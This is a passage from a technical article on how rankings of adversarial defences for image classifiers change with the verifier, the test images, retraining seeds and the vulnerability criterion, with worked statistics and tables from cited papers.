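The winning program in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds on the class scores and splits the problem into smaller cases where the bounds are too loose. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, though many of the problems did not involve images.

One set of problems used two CIFAR-100 networks, with 2.5 million and 3.8 million parameters. Given 100 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved 127 of 200 images safe, found adversarial examples for 33 and left 40 undecided. The images were harder than average because the organisers of this set had removed those that a quick method could certify. α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 cases safe for the largest image classifier, which had 138 million parameters, but some of these cases allowed changes to only a single pixel.

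A proof of safety also depends on the software being correct. Ladner and colleagues report that 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A claim that no adversarial example exists is much harder to check than an adversarial example, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof that another program can verify. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs on rounded numbers. Rounding could change the result for a few borderline images, which matters when the lead is only 12.

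### The limits of proof

Exact counts are still mostly limited to networks much smaller than those at the top of RobustBench. Carlini, Katz and colleagues suggested testing a defence on a small network, reasoning that a defence that fails on large problems will probably fail on small ones too. They tested adversarial training this way. In the 35 L∞ searches that finished both with and without the defence, the minimum distance rose on average from 0.039 to 0.165, although it fell in seven of them. This is good evidence that the defence does more than hide adversarial examples from attacks. It is much weaker evidence of how the defence would rank on a larger network, since the choice of network can change V by hundreds of images.

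The same network design can give different results each time it is trained. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) trained ten networks on each of two datasets, changing only the random seed and stopping at the same test accuracy. The share of inputs that could be certified as robust varied greatly between networks. An exact count for one trained network therefore cannot be assumed to hold for others trained the same way.

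A proof covers only the changes that the constraints describe. The method of Tjeng and colleagues can handle changes measured in the L∞ or L1 norm and some others, such as certain blurs. Changes measured in the L2 norm need a different kind of solver.

Ranking by certified images also favours defences that are easy to verify. Tjeng and colleagues demonstrated this by setting to zero the smallest 80% of weights in the first layer of an MNIST network and the smallest 25% in the second. V was between 1,018 and 2,663 before the change and between 1,081 and 1,404 after it. The upper bound fell by almost half, even though the verifier found 63 more vulnerable images. The simpler network was easier to verify, but there is no evidence that it was more robust.

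The most successful certified training methods use interval arithmetic during training to estimate the worst loss that any allowed change to an image could cause, and adjust the network to reduce it. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that the resulting networks are easier to verify but generally misclassify far more unaltered images than ordinary networks do. The balance between verifiability and accuracy depends on settings that the developer chooses, so they argue that comparing one configuration of each method is misleading. They instead compare methods across the whole range of trade-offs, and find that recent progress is smaller than earlier papers suggested and that no method is best across the whole range.

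Ranking defences by upper bounds can be badly misleading. In the 8/255 comparison, the ordinary seven-layer network has at most 2,170 vulnerable images. The top defence on RobustBench has at least 1,997 at the same budget, but it has no certificates, so its upper bound is 9,368, the number of images it labels correctly. The seven-layer network would therefore rank far ahead, even though it mislabels 4,281 images without any attack, compared with 632 for the RobustBench defence.

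## Tests that change the images

Even an exact count of vulnerable images applies only to the images tested. A different set can change a defence's count, and sometimes the ranking of defences. The choice of images matters most on ImageNet, where attacks take so long that researchers often test on a sample of about 1,000.

### Defence-friendly images

Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, set out to show that some pictures are hard to attack on many different networks. They called these pictures defence-friendly, because defences also recover their correct labels more easily. To avoid pictures that the networks had seen in training, they collected new ones:

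1. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and downloaded about a million recent pictures.
2. They kept the 434,337 pictures that three undefended networks (DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3) all labelled correctly.
3. They attacked these with PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.01, about 2.5 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, and kept the 15,554 that all three networks still labelled correctly.

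They then compared sets of 5,000 of these robust pictures with random sets of 5,000 from ImageNet. Under the same attack, VGG-16, which had not been used to choose the robust pictures, was 54.1% accurate on the robust sets and between 0.0% and 0.7% accurate on the random ones, so much of the robustness carried over to a new network. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 labelled almost all the robust pictures correctly, but that proves little because both had been used to choose them.

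The vulnerable count follows a less simple pattern. The next table gives V for undefended VGG-16 on one random set and one robust set, calculated from the published accuracies.

| L∞ budget | V, 5,000 random images | V, 5,000 robust images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3,555 | 2,255 |
| 0.02 | 3,565 | 3,655 |
| 0.04 | 3,580 | 4,415 |

The robust set has 1,300 fewer vulnerable images than the random set at the smallest budget, but 835 more at the largest. It has more at the largest budget because only correctly labelled images can be vulnerable, and VGG-16 labels 99.2% of the robust images correctly without an attack, compared with 71.8% of the random ones. A set of easy images can therefore raise or lower V.

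Pestana and colleagues also tested two defences on a robust set and a non-robust one. One was BaRT, with its random transformations, and the other was ResUpNet, their own earlier defence, which tries to remove the attacker's changes before classification. These are the accuracies under PGD at a budget of 0.01:

| | ResNet-50, non-robust set | ResNet-50, robust set | VGG-16, non-robust set | VGG-16, robust set |
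|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 99.8% | 0% | 54.3% |
| BaRT | 5.9% | 93.9% | 1.1% | 55.4% |
| ResUpNet | 28.0% | 86.0% | 12.0% | 69.2% |

For ResNet-50 the order reverses completely, and having no defence looks best on the robust set. For VGG-16 the order is the same on both sets. The way the images were selected probably explains the difference. Every image in the robust set had to survive this attack on an undefended ResNet-50, so a defence could only make the result worse there. Across the seven networks tested, BaRT and ResUpNet changed places at this budget only for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, both of which were used to select the images. A ranking should therefore not use test images chosen by their behaviour on a network in the comparison.

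To detect a biased test set, Pestana and colleagues propose three scores. Each depends on a chosen attack and network.

- The Adversarial Robust Dataset (ARD) score is the share of images whose label the attack fails to change at a given budget.
- The Adversarial Minimum Perturbation (AMP) score is the smallest budget at which the attack changes the labels of a chosen share of the images, such as 50% or 90%.
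- The Adversarial Defense-friendly (ADF) score is the share of images that a given defence recovers after an attack with a small budget.

With VGG-16 and a budget of 0.01, the ARD score was 0.03 or 0.04 on the non-robust sets and 0.51 to 0.53 on the robust ones. The ADF score with BaRT rose similarly, from 0.06–0.08 to 0.56–0.59. The AMP score barely separated the sets, at 0.01 or less for both. ARD compares the label under attack with the label the network gave before the attack, whether or not that label was correct. It therefore equals one minus the adversarial frequency of Bastani and colleagues, as estimated by an attack. ARD also depends on the network, since the same robust set scores 0.51 with VGG-16 and 1.00 with ResNet-50.

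Pestana and colleagues warn that some researchers have hand-picked clean images and then reported defence accuracies close to 100%. They do not name the papers, so it is hard to judge how common the practice is. A simple precaution is to draw the images at random before running any defence and to publish the list.

### Keeping only images that every defence labels correctly

Because V leaves out clean errors, each defence has its own set of images that can count as vulnerable. A researcher can remove this difference by keeping only the images that every defence in the comparison labels correctly before the attack. Both defences then start with the same number of correct labels, and the comparison is paired because each image gives one result under A and one under B.

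Counting only the images that all the defences label correctly when unaltered removes the advantage that a defence gains by mislabelling more of them. In the earlier invented comparison, A had 500 clean errors and 3,500 vulnerable images out of 10,000, and B had 1,800 and 2,600. If B mislabels all 500 of the images that A mislabels, the common set has 8,200 images. B's count stays at 2,600, but the common set excludes 1,300 images that A labelled correctly. If 900 of those were vulnerable under A, the two defences tie at 2,600. If 1,200 were, A's count falls to 2,300 and A ranks first.

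The images that drop out are probably harder than average. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) studied seven undefended ImageNet networks in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*. When a network gave similar probabilities to its top two classes, a smaller change to the image was usually enough to cause an error. For PGD, the ratio of the two probabilities had a moderate correlation of −0.58 with the size of the L∞ change.

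Pestana and colleagues doubt that the gap between a model's top two scores is a reliable sign of robustness, because many non-robust images had a larger gap than robust ones in their tests on an undefended ResNet-50. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) reports a strong correlation between this gap and an image's distance from the decision boundary in almost all of the adversarially trained CIFAR models it examined, most of them from RobustBench. The second result is more relevant to rankings of defences. It suggests that the images some defences barely classify correctly are also the easiest to attack, and a common set leaves out many of them.

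The common set can also become small. Ozbulak and colleagues kept only the images that all seven networks labelled correctly, which left 19,025, or about 38% of the ImageNet validation set. The RobustBench network with the fewest vulnerable images labels only 4,473 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so including it alone would discard more than half the test set for every other defence. It could also change the order of two other defences whose own results had not changed. A careful report would therefore give counts for both the common set and the full test set.

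### Sampling error

Some random samples contain more easy images than others. Ozbulak and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 images each from their set of 19,025. For each sample, they measured how often adversarial examples made on one network also fooled another. The highest and lowest rates differed by up to 12.5 percentage points.

That is the difference between the highest and lowest of 10,000 draws. If the true rate is near 50%, chance alone produces a range of about 12 points over that many draws, while two typical draws differ by only about 2 points. That is still enough to change the ranking of defences whose developers each tested on their own 1,000 images.

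Testing both defences on the same images reduces the problem, because a hard image then tends to count against both. The analysis has to take the pairing into account. Suppose A has 2,650 vulnerable images out of 10,000 and B has 2,600, with this overlap:

| | Vulnerable under B | Not vulnerable under B |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable under A | 2,400 | 250 |
| Not vulnerable under A | 200 | 7,150 |

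The 2,400 images that are vulnerable under both defences and the 7,150 that are vulnerable under neither cannot help to decide between them. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the other 450. If the defences were equally good, each of these images would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, like 450 tosses of a fair coin. The difference between the two sides would then have a standard deviation of √450, or about 21. The test statistic is the observed difference divided by this number:

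(250 − 200) / √(250 + 200) = 50 / 21.2 ≈ 2.4.

If the defences were equally good, a value at least this far from zero would occur about 2% of the time, so the lead is probably real. An analyst who treated the two results as separate samples of 10,000 would get a statistic of about 0.8, which would occur by chance about 42% of the time, and would wrongly conclude that the test could not separate the defences.

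The test result depends on how much the two sets of vulnerable images overlap, as well as on the difference in their sizes. If 2,650 images are vulnerable under A and 2,600 under B, the number vulnerable under only one defence could be anywhere from 50, if every image vulnerable under B is also vulnerable under A, to 5,250, if no image is vulnerable under both. The statistic could therefore be anywhere from 7.1 down to 0.7. Readers can't run the test from a leaderboard that publishes only percentages.

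The number of images also matters. With 1,000 images in the same proportions, 25 are vulnerable only under A and 20 only under B. The statistic falls to 5/√45, or about 0.75, so the lead is almost no evidence of a real difference between the defences.

Researchers still test on reduced sets to save computing time. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026), Wang tested a module that replaces the last stage of a defended network and labels each image by its distance from a typical example of each class. Wang used a fixed random quarter of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets, or 2,500 images from each, and 40 attack steps instead of the usual 100. The smallest reported improvement was on CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy rose from 42.7% to 43.1%, a gain of about 10 images. A gain of 10 is significant at the usual 5% level only if no more than 26 images in total switched between robust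 and not robust.

The largest improvement, 5.6 points on CIFAR-10, is about 140 of the 2,500 images. Sampling error can't explain it, since the test statistic would be 2.8 even if the result had changed on every image.

Wang argues that the reduced set-up does not affect direct comparisons, because the settings were the same for every model. Using the same images makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't remove sampling error. The module also computes its typical examples partly from the other images in the same batch, so an image's label, and therefore its vulnerability, can depend on which images accompany it.

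### Whether defences leave the same images vulnerable

The paired test works best when two defences fail on mostly the same images. Pan (2026) provides some direct evidence on this in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, a paper about fast adversarial training, which saves time by training on a one-step attack. This training sometimes leads to "catastrophic overfitting", in which the network suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to stronger attacks while still resisting the one-step attack.

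Pan recorded which of 500 images survived AutoAttack under 16 healthy models (those that had not collapsed in this way). Pan measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two models put the images in the same order of difficulty and −1 when the orders are opposite. Pairs of healthy models had values between 0.79 and 0.91, with a mean of 0.82. The value for a collapsed model was 0.386.

A baseline that uses only the difficulty of the unaltered images reaches 0.79, and Pan concludes that much of the 0.82 agreement reflects generic difficulty rather than anything specific to attacks. Clean errors probably contribute as well, since an image that both models mislabel before any attack counts as not surviving for both. Agreement could therefore be lower on which images are vulnerable in the strict sense, which excludes clean errors.

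The figures give a rough idea of how large a lead has to be to be statistically significant. Suppose each image either survives or doesn't, and about half survive, as they do under Pan's best CIFAR-10 models. A τ of 0.82 then means that two models disagree on about 9% of the images, or 900 out of 10,000. By McNemar's test, one model would need at least 59 more robust images than the other to reach the 5% level. With a τ of 0.91, they would disagree on 450 images, and a lead of 42 would be enough.

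These estimates apply to closely related defences, since Pan's models were all adversarially trained under a shared protocol. An adversarially trained network might agree much less with a purifier.

Other evidence suggests that difficulty depends partly on the image. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, ranked CIFAR images by the smallest change that made a given network misclassify them. The ranking was similar across attacks, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.95 between a one-step attack and each of five others. However, they used undefended networks, and a defence might protect some kinds of image more than others.

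### Retraining the same defence

McNemar's test allows for the choice of images but not for chance in training. Training starts from random numbers, which a "seed" determines. Pan trained one defence four times on CIFAR-10 and tested each network with AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Seed | Clean accuracy | Robust images | Vulnerable images, V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.46% | 5,019 | 2,927 |
| 1 | 80.62% | 5,040 | 3,022 |
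| 2 | 79.35% | 5,061 | 2,874 |
| 3 | 79.28% | 5,060 | 2,868 |

V varies by 154 images, while the number of robust images varies by only 42. The second network labels more unaltered images correctly, and most of the extra ones are vulnerable. Judging by these four runs, V has a standard deviation of about 71 between seeds, so two copies of the same defence would often differ by 100 images. A lead of 50 may be good evidence that one trained network is better than another, but it is very weak evidence that one training method is better if the researchers used each method only once.

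*Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports five runs of one defence on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far fewer training images than others. Based on its accuracies before and after a PGD attack, the number of vulnerable images per 10,000 ranges from 2,349 to 2,447 across the runs, a difference of 98, while the number of robust images varies by 40. The paper describes its results as consistent across runs, which is fair for robust accuracy but less so for the number of vulnerable images.

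The spread across seeds differs greatly between methods. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) trained four defences with three seeds each, and robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.7 points. Among more than 20 methods that Pan lists for CIFAR-10, the standard deviation ranges from 0.08 points to more than 25. The largest values come from methods whose training sometimes collapses. Pan's own defence resets the network to a running average of its earlier states when robustness drops sharply during training. Without this safeguard, training collapsed with two of the four seeds, leaving about 8,500 vulnerable images each, compared with about 2,900 for each of the other two, so a developer who tried only one of the successful seeds would miss the problem.

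Certified robustness can vary even more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* used 100 test images for each of its ten MNIST networks. At an L∞ budget of 0.007, a verifier certified 54.3% of the images on average. The standard deviation between seeds was 28.9 points, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy. The paper argues that variation on this scale makes many published improvements in certified robustness unconvincing. That conclusion is too strong, because its networks were trained without a defence, and networks trained for certification may vary much less. But none of the eleven papers it surveyed reported a confidence interval, so readers cannot check whether those networks do vary less.

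The same paper tested whether a seed that gives good results on some images also does so on others. It split the 100 images into two halves and compared the networks' results on each. The correlation between halves was at least 0.966 on MNIST, but as low as 0.311 on pictures of frost on Mars. The low Mars correlation may partly be noise, because the Mars networks typically differed by about 6 percentage points, which is only three images in a half of 50.

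Retraining may also change which images are vulnerable. Pan followed 1,000 images through a collapse in two separately trained copies of a network, and the orders in which the images lost their robustness agreed moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.48. Both training runs failed, so two healthy copies could agree more closely. The images that lost their robustness first tended to be those that the healthy network had classified correctly by only a small margin.

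### Differences between classes

A single total also hides differences between kinds of picture. In *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, the classes with few training pictures did worse than the test set as a whole, both before and after the attack:

| | All classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 46.35% | 38.38% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 22.31% | 17.84% |
| Vulnerable images per 10,000 | 2,404 | 2,054 |
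| Attack success rate | 51.9% | 53.5% |

By vulnerable count the rare classes look safer, but only because the network mislabels more of their unaltered images.

The mix of classes in the test set can also affect how defences rank. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* divided the 100 classes into ten groups, from the most common to the rarest. Its method had the highest robustness in every group except the most common one. Robal, an earlier defence, did well on that group and worst of all on the rarest, so a test set made up mostly of common classes could put Robal ahead. Selecting images by difficulty can also distort the mix. The robust images that Pestana and colleagues collected include none from 396 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

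## Tests that change the vulnerability criterion

A ranking can change even if the images and the trained networks stay the same, because it also depends on the norm, the budget and the rule for counting an image as vulnerable.

### One budget out of many

Suppose two defences label the same five images correctly. The table gives each image's minimum adversarial distance, in steps of 1/255, and the number of vulnerable images at three budgets.

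| Defence | Distances of the five images | V at 4/255 | V at 8/255 | V at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 12, 12, 12 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

B ranks first at 4/255, A ranks first at 8/255, and they tie at 12/255. A user who is unsure of the attacker's budget can weight the counts by the probability of each budget. If the budget is 4/255 with probability p and 8/255 otherwise, the expected count is 2 for A and 5 × (1 − p) for B, so B is better when p is above 0.6.

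Dong and colleagues reported crossings of this kind in 2019, when they plotted the accuracy of eight CIFAR-10 networks against the budget. One network used PGD adversarial training, and another used TRADES, a form of adversarial training with a separate term for accuracy on unaltered pictures. Under attack, the TRADES network was more accurate than the PGD network at an L∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13 steps) but less accurate at 0.15 (about 38 steps). Dong and colleagues advised researchers to publish whole curves instead of single points.

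That crossing may not appear in the vulnerable counts. Clean accuracy was 84.9% for TRADES and 87.3% for PGD training, so V is higher for TRADES only where its robust accuracy is more than 2.4 points below that of PGD training. The crossing is also weak evidence about rankings at 8/255, since 0.15 is nearly five times that budget.

### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues rank defences by the whole curve of robust accuracy. They first estimate the minimum adversarial distance of every image under every defence. For each image they then take the largest of these distances across all the defences. The result is the "defence frontier", the curve of an imaginary classifier that is as hard to fool on each image as the best defence in the pool. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) of a defence f is

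DOI(f) = area under the curve of f / area under the defence frontier.

Both areas run from a budget of zero to the budget at which the frontier falls to zero.

The area is the mean minimum adversarial distance over the whole test set. An image with a distance of 12/255 is robust at every budget below 12/255, so it adds 12/255 to the total before division by the number of images. A clean error has a distance of zero, so the index, unlike V, penalises clean errors.

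In the five-image example, the mean distance is 7.6 steps for A and 6 for B. The frontier distances are 6, 6, 12, 12 and 12, with a mean of 9.6. The index is 7.6 / 9.6 = 79% for A and 6 / 9.6 = 62.5% for B.

These scores depend on which defences are in the pool. Suppose a third defence has a distance of 20 on the first image and zero on the rest. The frontier's mean rises to 12.4, and the scores of A and B fall to 61% and 48%, although neither defence has changed. A still ranks above B, because every defence has the same denominator. Changing the pool therefore doesn't change the order, but scores from different pools aren't comparable. Scionis and colleagues have released a fixed reference pool for this reason.

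A defence that masks its gradients can distort the scores too. Attacks overestimate its distances, which raises its score and may raise the frontier, lowering the scores of other defences. Scionis and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks with full access to the network, which they concede do not evaluate such defences faithfully.

### Building the attack ensembles

The accuracy of the index depends on the accuracy of the distances used to compute it. Scionis and colleagues estimated these distances with ensembles of attacks that each search for the smallest successful change to an image, and kept the smallest one found for each image. They measured computation in queries, meaning forward or backward passes through the network. They built each ensemble by repeatedly adding the block of queries that most reduced, per query, the gap between the ensemble's result and the result of running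 the whole pool of attacks at full length.

The ensembles were built on 17 defences and tested on 13 others, using 1,000 images per network. With 12,000 queries, the ensemble's curve was at least as close to the best known curve as AutoAttack's on all 13 held-out defences in the L1 norm, 12 in L2 and 10 in L∞. At the usual single L∞ budget of 8/255, however, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of the 13, and AutoAttack's robust accuracy was 0.2 points lower on average, so there is little reason to replace AutoAttack for counting vulnerable images at that budget.

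To save time, Scionis and colleagues also suggest rejecting a new defence if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000. More queries can only lower the new defence's curve, so they would skip the other 8,000. This is a sensible screening rule, but it does not prove that the new defence ranks below the established one.

### How far the order moves

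Ranking by the index can differ greatly from ranking at one budget. The next table covers four of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences in the L2 norm, under the 12,000-query ensemble, using the paper's labels.

| Defence | Norm used in training | Robust accuracy at 0.5 | Rank at 0.5 | DOI | Rank by DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | L2 | 73.4% | 2 | 70.4% | 4 |
| C19 | L∞ | 70.3% | 5 | 59.5% | 8 |
| C8 | L1 | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9% | 3 |
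| C9 | L1, L2 and L∞ | 58.9% | 15 | 60.4% | 7 |

At a budget of 0.5, C9 has 114 fewer robust images per 1,000 than C19. C9 still ranks one place higher on the index, because its curve falls more slowly and crosses C19's at a larger budget.

In the L∞ norm, which most published comparisons use, the rankings by robust accuracy at 8/255 and by DOI nearly agree. No CIFAR-10 defence moves more than two places between them. C6 moves the most, from third by robust accuracy (66.7%), behind C4 (67.9%) and C19 (67.8%), to first by DOI.

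Scionis and colleagues also ranked the defences by AutoAttack at ten perturbation budgets (ε). In L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places somewhere in the range. In L∞, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places. Because the budgets span a wide range, these figures overstate the effect of a small change in ε.

The choice of norm matters more. These are ranks by DOI among the same 20 defences:

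| Defence | Norm used in training | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | L∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C8 | L1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C9 | L1, L2 and L∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| C16 | L0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

Someone who knew only the L∞ ranking would choose C6, which is one of the weaker defences against the other kinds of change. The rankings differ less on ImageNet, where the same five networks take the top five places in L0, L1 and L2, and four of them are also in the top five in L∞.

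### When the budget is known

The index is the wrong measure if the attacker's budget is known. Suppose a check on incoming images limits the attacker to 4/255. In the five-image example, B then has no vulnerable images and A has two. The index still ranks A higher because three of its images have a distance of 12/255, which is far more than this attacker can use.

The area gives the range from 8/255 to 12/255 the same weight as the range from 0 to 4/255, though attackers may not be equally interested in both. It also averages over images, so A's mean of 7.6 steps does not show the two images that break after a single step. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area does not show whether a defence is stronger against small changes or large ones, and advise users to look at the part of the curve that matters to them.

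The argument for the index is that 8/255 is usually chosen by convention rather than based on any attacker's limits. In that case, though, the full curve of V(ε) is more informative than the area under it, and a user who roughly knows the budget can weight the curve accordingly.

### Adversarial hypervolume

Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, proposed an area based on the classifier's confidence in the true class. They calculate this "adversarial hypervolume" for each image:

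1. Choose a maximum budget, such as 8/255 in L∞, and divide it into ten equal steps.
2. At each step, use an attack to push the probability p of the true class as low as possible.
3. Convert p into the score 1 + log p / log m, where m is the number of classes, and replace any negative score with zero.
4. Average the scores over the ten steps.

With ten classes, the score is 1 when p = 1, about 0.70 when p = 0.5 and 0 when p = 0.1. A defence's hypervolume is its mean score over all images, and a higher value is supposed to indicate a better defence.

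Ranking by hypervolume can reverse a clear result. In the L∞ comparison by Guo and colleagues, a WideResNet-28-10 had a clean accuracy of 92.44% and a robust accuracy of 72.35%, so V = 2,009 vulnerable images per 10,000. A WideResNet-34-10 had accuracies of 86.68% and 60.27%, so V = 2,641. The first network has fewer clean errors and fewer vulnerable images, but its hypervolume is lower, at 0.702 against 0.750.

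Guo and colleagues suggest that a lower hypervolume may reflect a more cautious, and possibly more robust, network. If so, the measure is a poor basis for a ranking. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by the same positive number changes its probabilities but not its predicted labels, so a developer could alter the hypervolume without changing V at any budget. A misclassified image can also receive a positive score, such as 0.48 when the true class has a probability of 0.3 and a wrong class has 0.4. The measure also still requires a choice of maximum budget.

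### Random changes instead of the worst one

A probabilistic criterion is based on the share of random changes that cause an error, rather than on whether any allowed change does. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods this way, using 229 trained networks on seven datasets.

They report the average share of random changes that leave a correct label correct, and the share of images for which at least 99% of random changes do so. The random changes move each pixel value by up to 0.03, slightly less than 8/255. The next table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results as counts per 10,000 images.

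| Training method | Clean errors | V under AutoAttack | Images that more than 1% of random changes break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 515 | 9,485 | 966 |
| On randomly altered pictures | 583 | 9,417 | 480 |
| PGD adversarial training | 1,617 | 3,749 | 167 |
| TRADES | 1,666 | 3,435 | 148 |

Every image that the standard network labels correctly is vulnerable to AutoAttack, but on average 97.64% of random changes to those images are harmless. The harmful changes can be a tiny fraction of those the budget allows, and an attacker finds them by searching rather than by chance. Training on randomly altered images halves the count in the last column but barely reduces vulnerability to AutoAttack.

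The random-change measures exclude clean errors, as V does, while the adversarial accuracy in the same comparison is calculated over all test images. Zhang and colleagues found that code from an earlier project included clean errors in the random-change measure, and they corrected it. They argue that an image that stays misclassified under every change is not robust in any useful sense.

That is reasonable, but it brings back the familiar objection to V. Suppose every picture undergoes a random change and nobody attacks. The standard network then makes about 740 errors per 10,000 pictures: 515 clean errors plus 2.36% of the other 9,485. The network with PGD adversarial training makes about 1,650, nearly all of them clean errors. Both totals ignore the few clean errors that a random change might correct. Zhang and colleagues conclude that resistance to random changes generally comes "for free"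 with adversarial training. They do report the loss of clean accuracy, which outweighs the benefit for someone who faces only random noise.

### How many changes succeed

V gives every vulnerable image the same weight, whether one in a billion possible changes causes a misclassification or almost all of them do, and whether a truck is mislabelled as an automobile or as a bird. In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2023) tried to measure how common the successful changes are, using a measure they call adversarial sparsity.

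The L∞ version uses only changes that move every pixel value by the full budget, either up or down. Each draw takes one such change at random and puts the pixel values in a random order. The attacker may then reverse the direction of the change, but only for the first m values in that order. The smallest m that lets the attacker cause an error is the sparsity for that draw, and each image's score is the average over 100 draws. A higher score means successful changes are rarer. If they were spread evenly, each increase of 1 would mean roughly half as many of them.

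An undefended CIFAR-10 network had a sparsity of 56.8, meaning that an attacker could typically succeed by controlling about 57 of an image's 3,072 values. Adding JPEG compression raised the sparsity to 80.9, although robust accuracy was 0% in both cases. JPEG compression would also rank better by V, with 1,090 fewer vulnerable images per 10,000, but only because it cut clean accuracy from 88% to 77.1%.

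Olivier and Raj take the rise in sparsity as evidence that JPEG compression gives real but partial protection. They may be right, but they find m with a version of PGD, and a defence that makes the search harder would also raise m. In the L2 norm, where sparsity is measured as an angle, JPEG compression lowered it from 0.180 to 0.161.

Sparsity ranks strong defences badly because, like adversarial severity, it covers only the vulnerable images. A large network with 65.83% robust accuracy had a sparsity of 202, while a small one with 47.19% had 277. Olivier and Raj suggest that the large network had fully protected the images that only a few changes could still fool, leaving only easier targets in the average. They think accuracy should stay the main measure for strong defences.

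### Estimates from gradients and margins

Some criteria avoid the attack altogether. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, estimate an image's distance from its loss and the gradient of that loss:

estimated distance = (ℓ₀ − ℓ) / size of the gradient,

where ℓ is the current loss and ℓ₀ is the lowest loss at which the classifier mislabels the image. For an L∞ budget, the size of the gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If ℓ = 0.2, ℓ₀ = 0.7 and the gradient has size 25, the estimate is 0.02, or about 5/255, so the image would count as vulnerable at 8/255. With a gradient of size 10 the estimate is about 13/255, and the image would count as safe.

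The formula treats the loss as linear, which is accurate only for very small changes. It also fails badly under gradient masking, because a gradient near zero gives an enormous estimated distance, so a defence that masks its gradient would rank first. Finlay and colleagues propose the gradient mainly for comparing images under one model, which is a more modest use.

*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* linked the gap between a classifier's top two scores to distance from the decision boundary. Measuring this gap takes even less computation, since it needs no gradient. But the gap cannot be used to rank networks, because doubling every score doubles the gap without changing any distance. A researcher could use either estimate to decide which images to attack first, but not to replace the count of vulnerable images.

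### Planted hard cases

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, use a similar estimate to choose difficult images. Their "canaries" are training images with deliberately wrong labels. The audit works like this:

1. Train a reference network on the original data, and find the wrong class with the highest score for each training image.
2. Estimate from the gradient how far an allowed change could shrink the gap between the true class and that wrong class.
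3. Take the 1% of images with the smallest estimated gap and replace their labels with the wrong class.
4. Train the defended network on the altered data.
5. Keep the canaries to which the network now gives the planted label.
6. Run PGD on these, within 8/255, to make the network return to the true label.

The recovery rate is the share of last-step attacks that succeed. MART, in the next table, is a form of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified images. The canary counts follow from the published rates and the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

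| Training method | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate | Canaries learned, out of 500 | Canaries turned back | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 51.31% | 36.82% | 337 | 307 | 91.10% |
| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 403 | 357 | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 490 | 315 | 64.29% |

Jung and Szyller conclude that the audit exposes failures that ordinary tests miss and separates defences with similar robust accuracy. The comparison of 91.10% with 36.82% gives little support to either conclusion. The attack success rate concerns correctly labelled test images that an attack turns into errors, while the recovery rate concerns mislabelled training images that an attack turns back into correct answers. A successful recovery would therefore not add to V.

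A planted label is also likely to be fragile, because it contradicts what the network learns from similar pictures. Jung and Szyller's results with TRADES suggest that this explains much of the gap. When they chose the canaries at random instead of choosing hard cases, the recovery rate was still 53.91%, compared with an attack success rate of 39.20%. Choosing hard cases raised recovery to 64.29%.

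The differences between defences are also hard to interpret, because each recovery rate has a different denominator. TRADES has by far the lowest rate, but it also learned 490 of the 500 planted labels. Out of all 500 canaries, the attack recovered 315 under TRADES and 307 under PGD adversarial training. On this measure, the large difference between the two disappears and MART ranks worst.

The planted labels also change the network under test. With PGD adversarial training, 1% of canaries lowered clean accuracy from 84.22% to 81.16% and raised robust accuracy from 49.43% to 51.31%. V therefore fell from 3,479 to 2,985 per 10,000, though some of that change may be ordinary variation between training runs. The audit may help in studying how a training method handles bad labels near the decision boundary, but it is weak evidence about which defence leaves fewer test images vulnerable.

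### Two kinds of adversarial example

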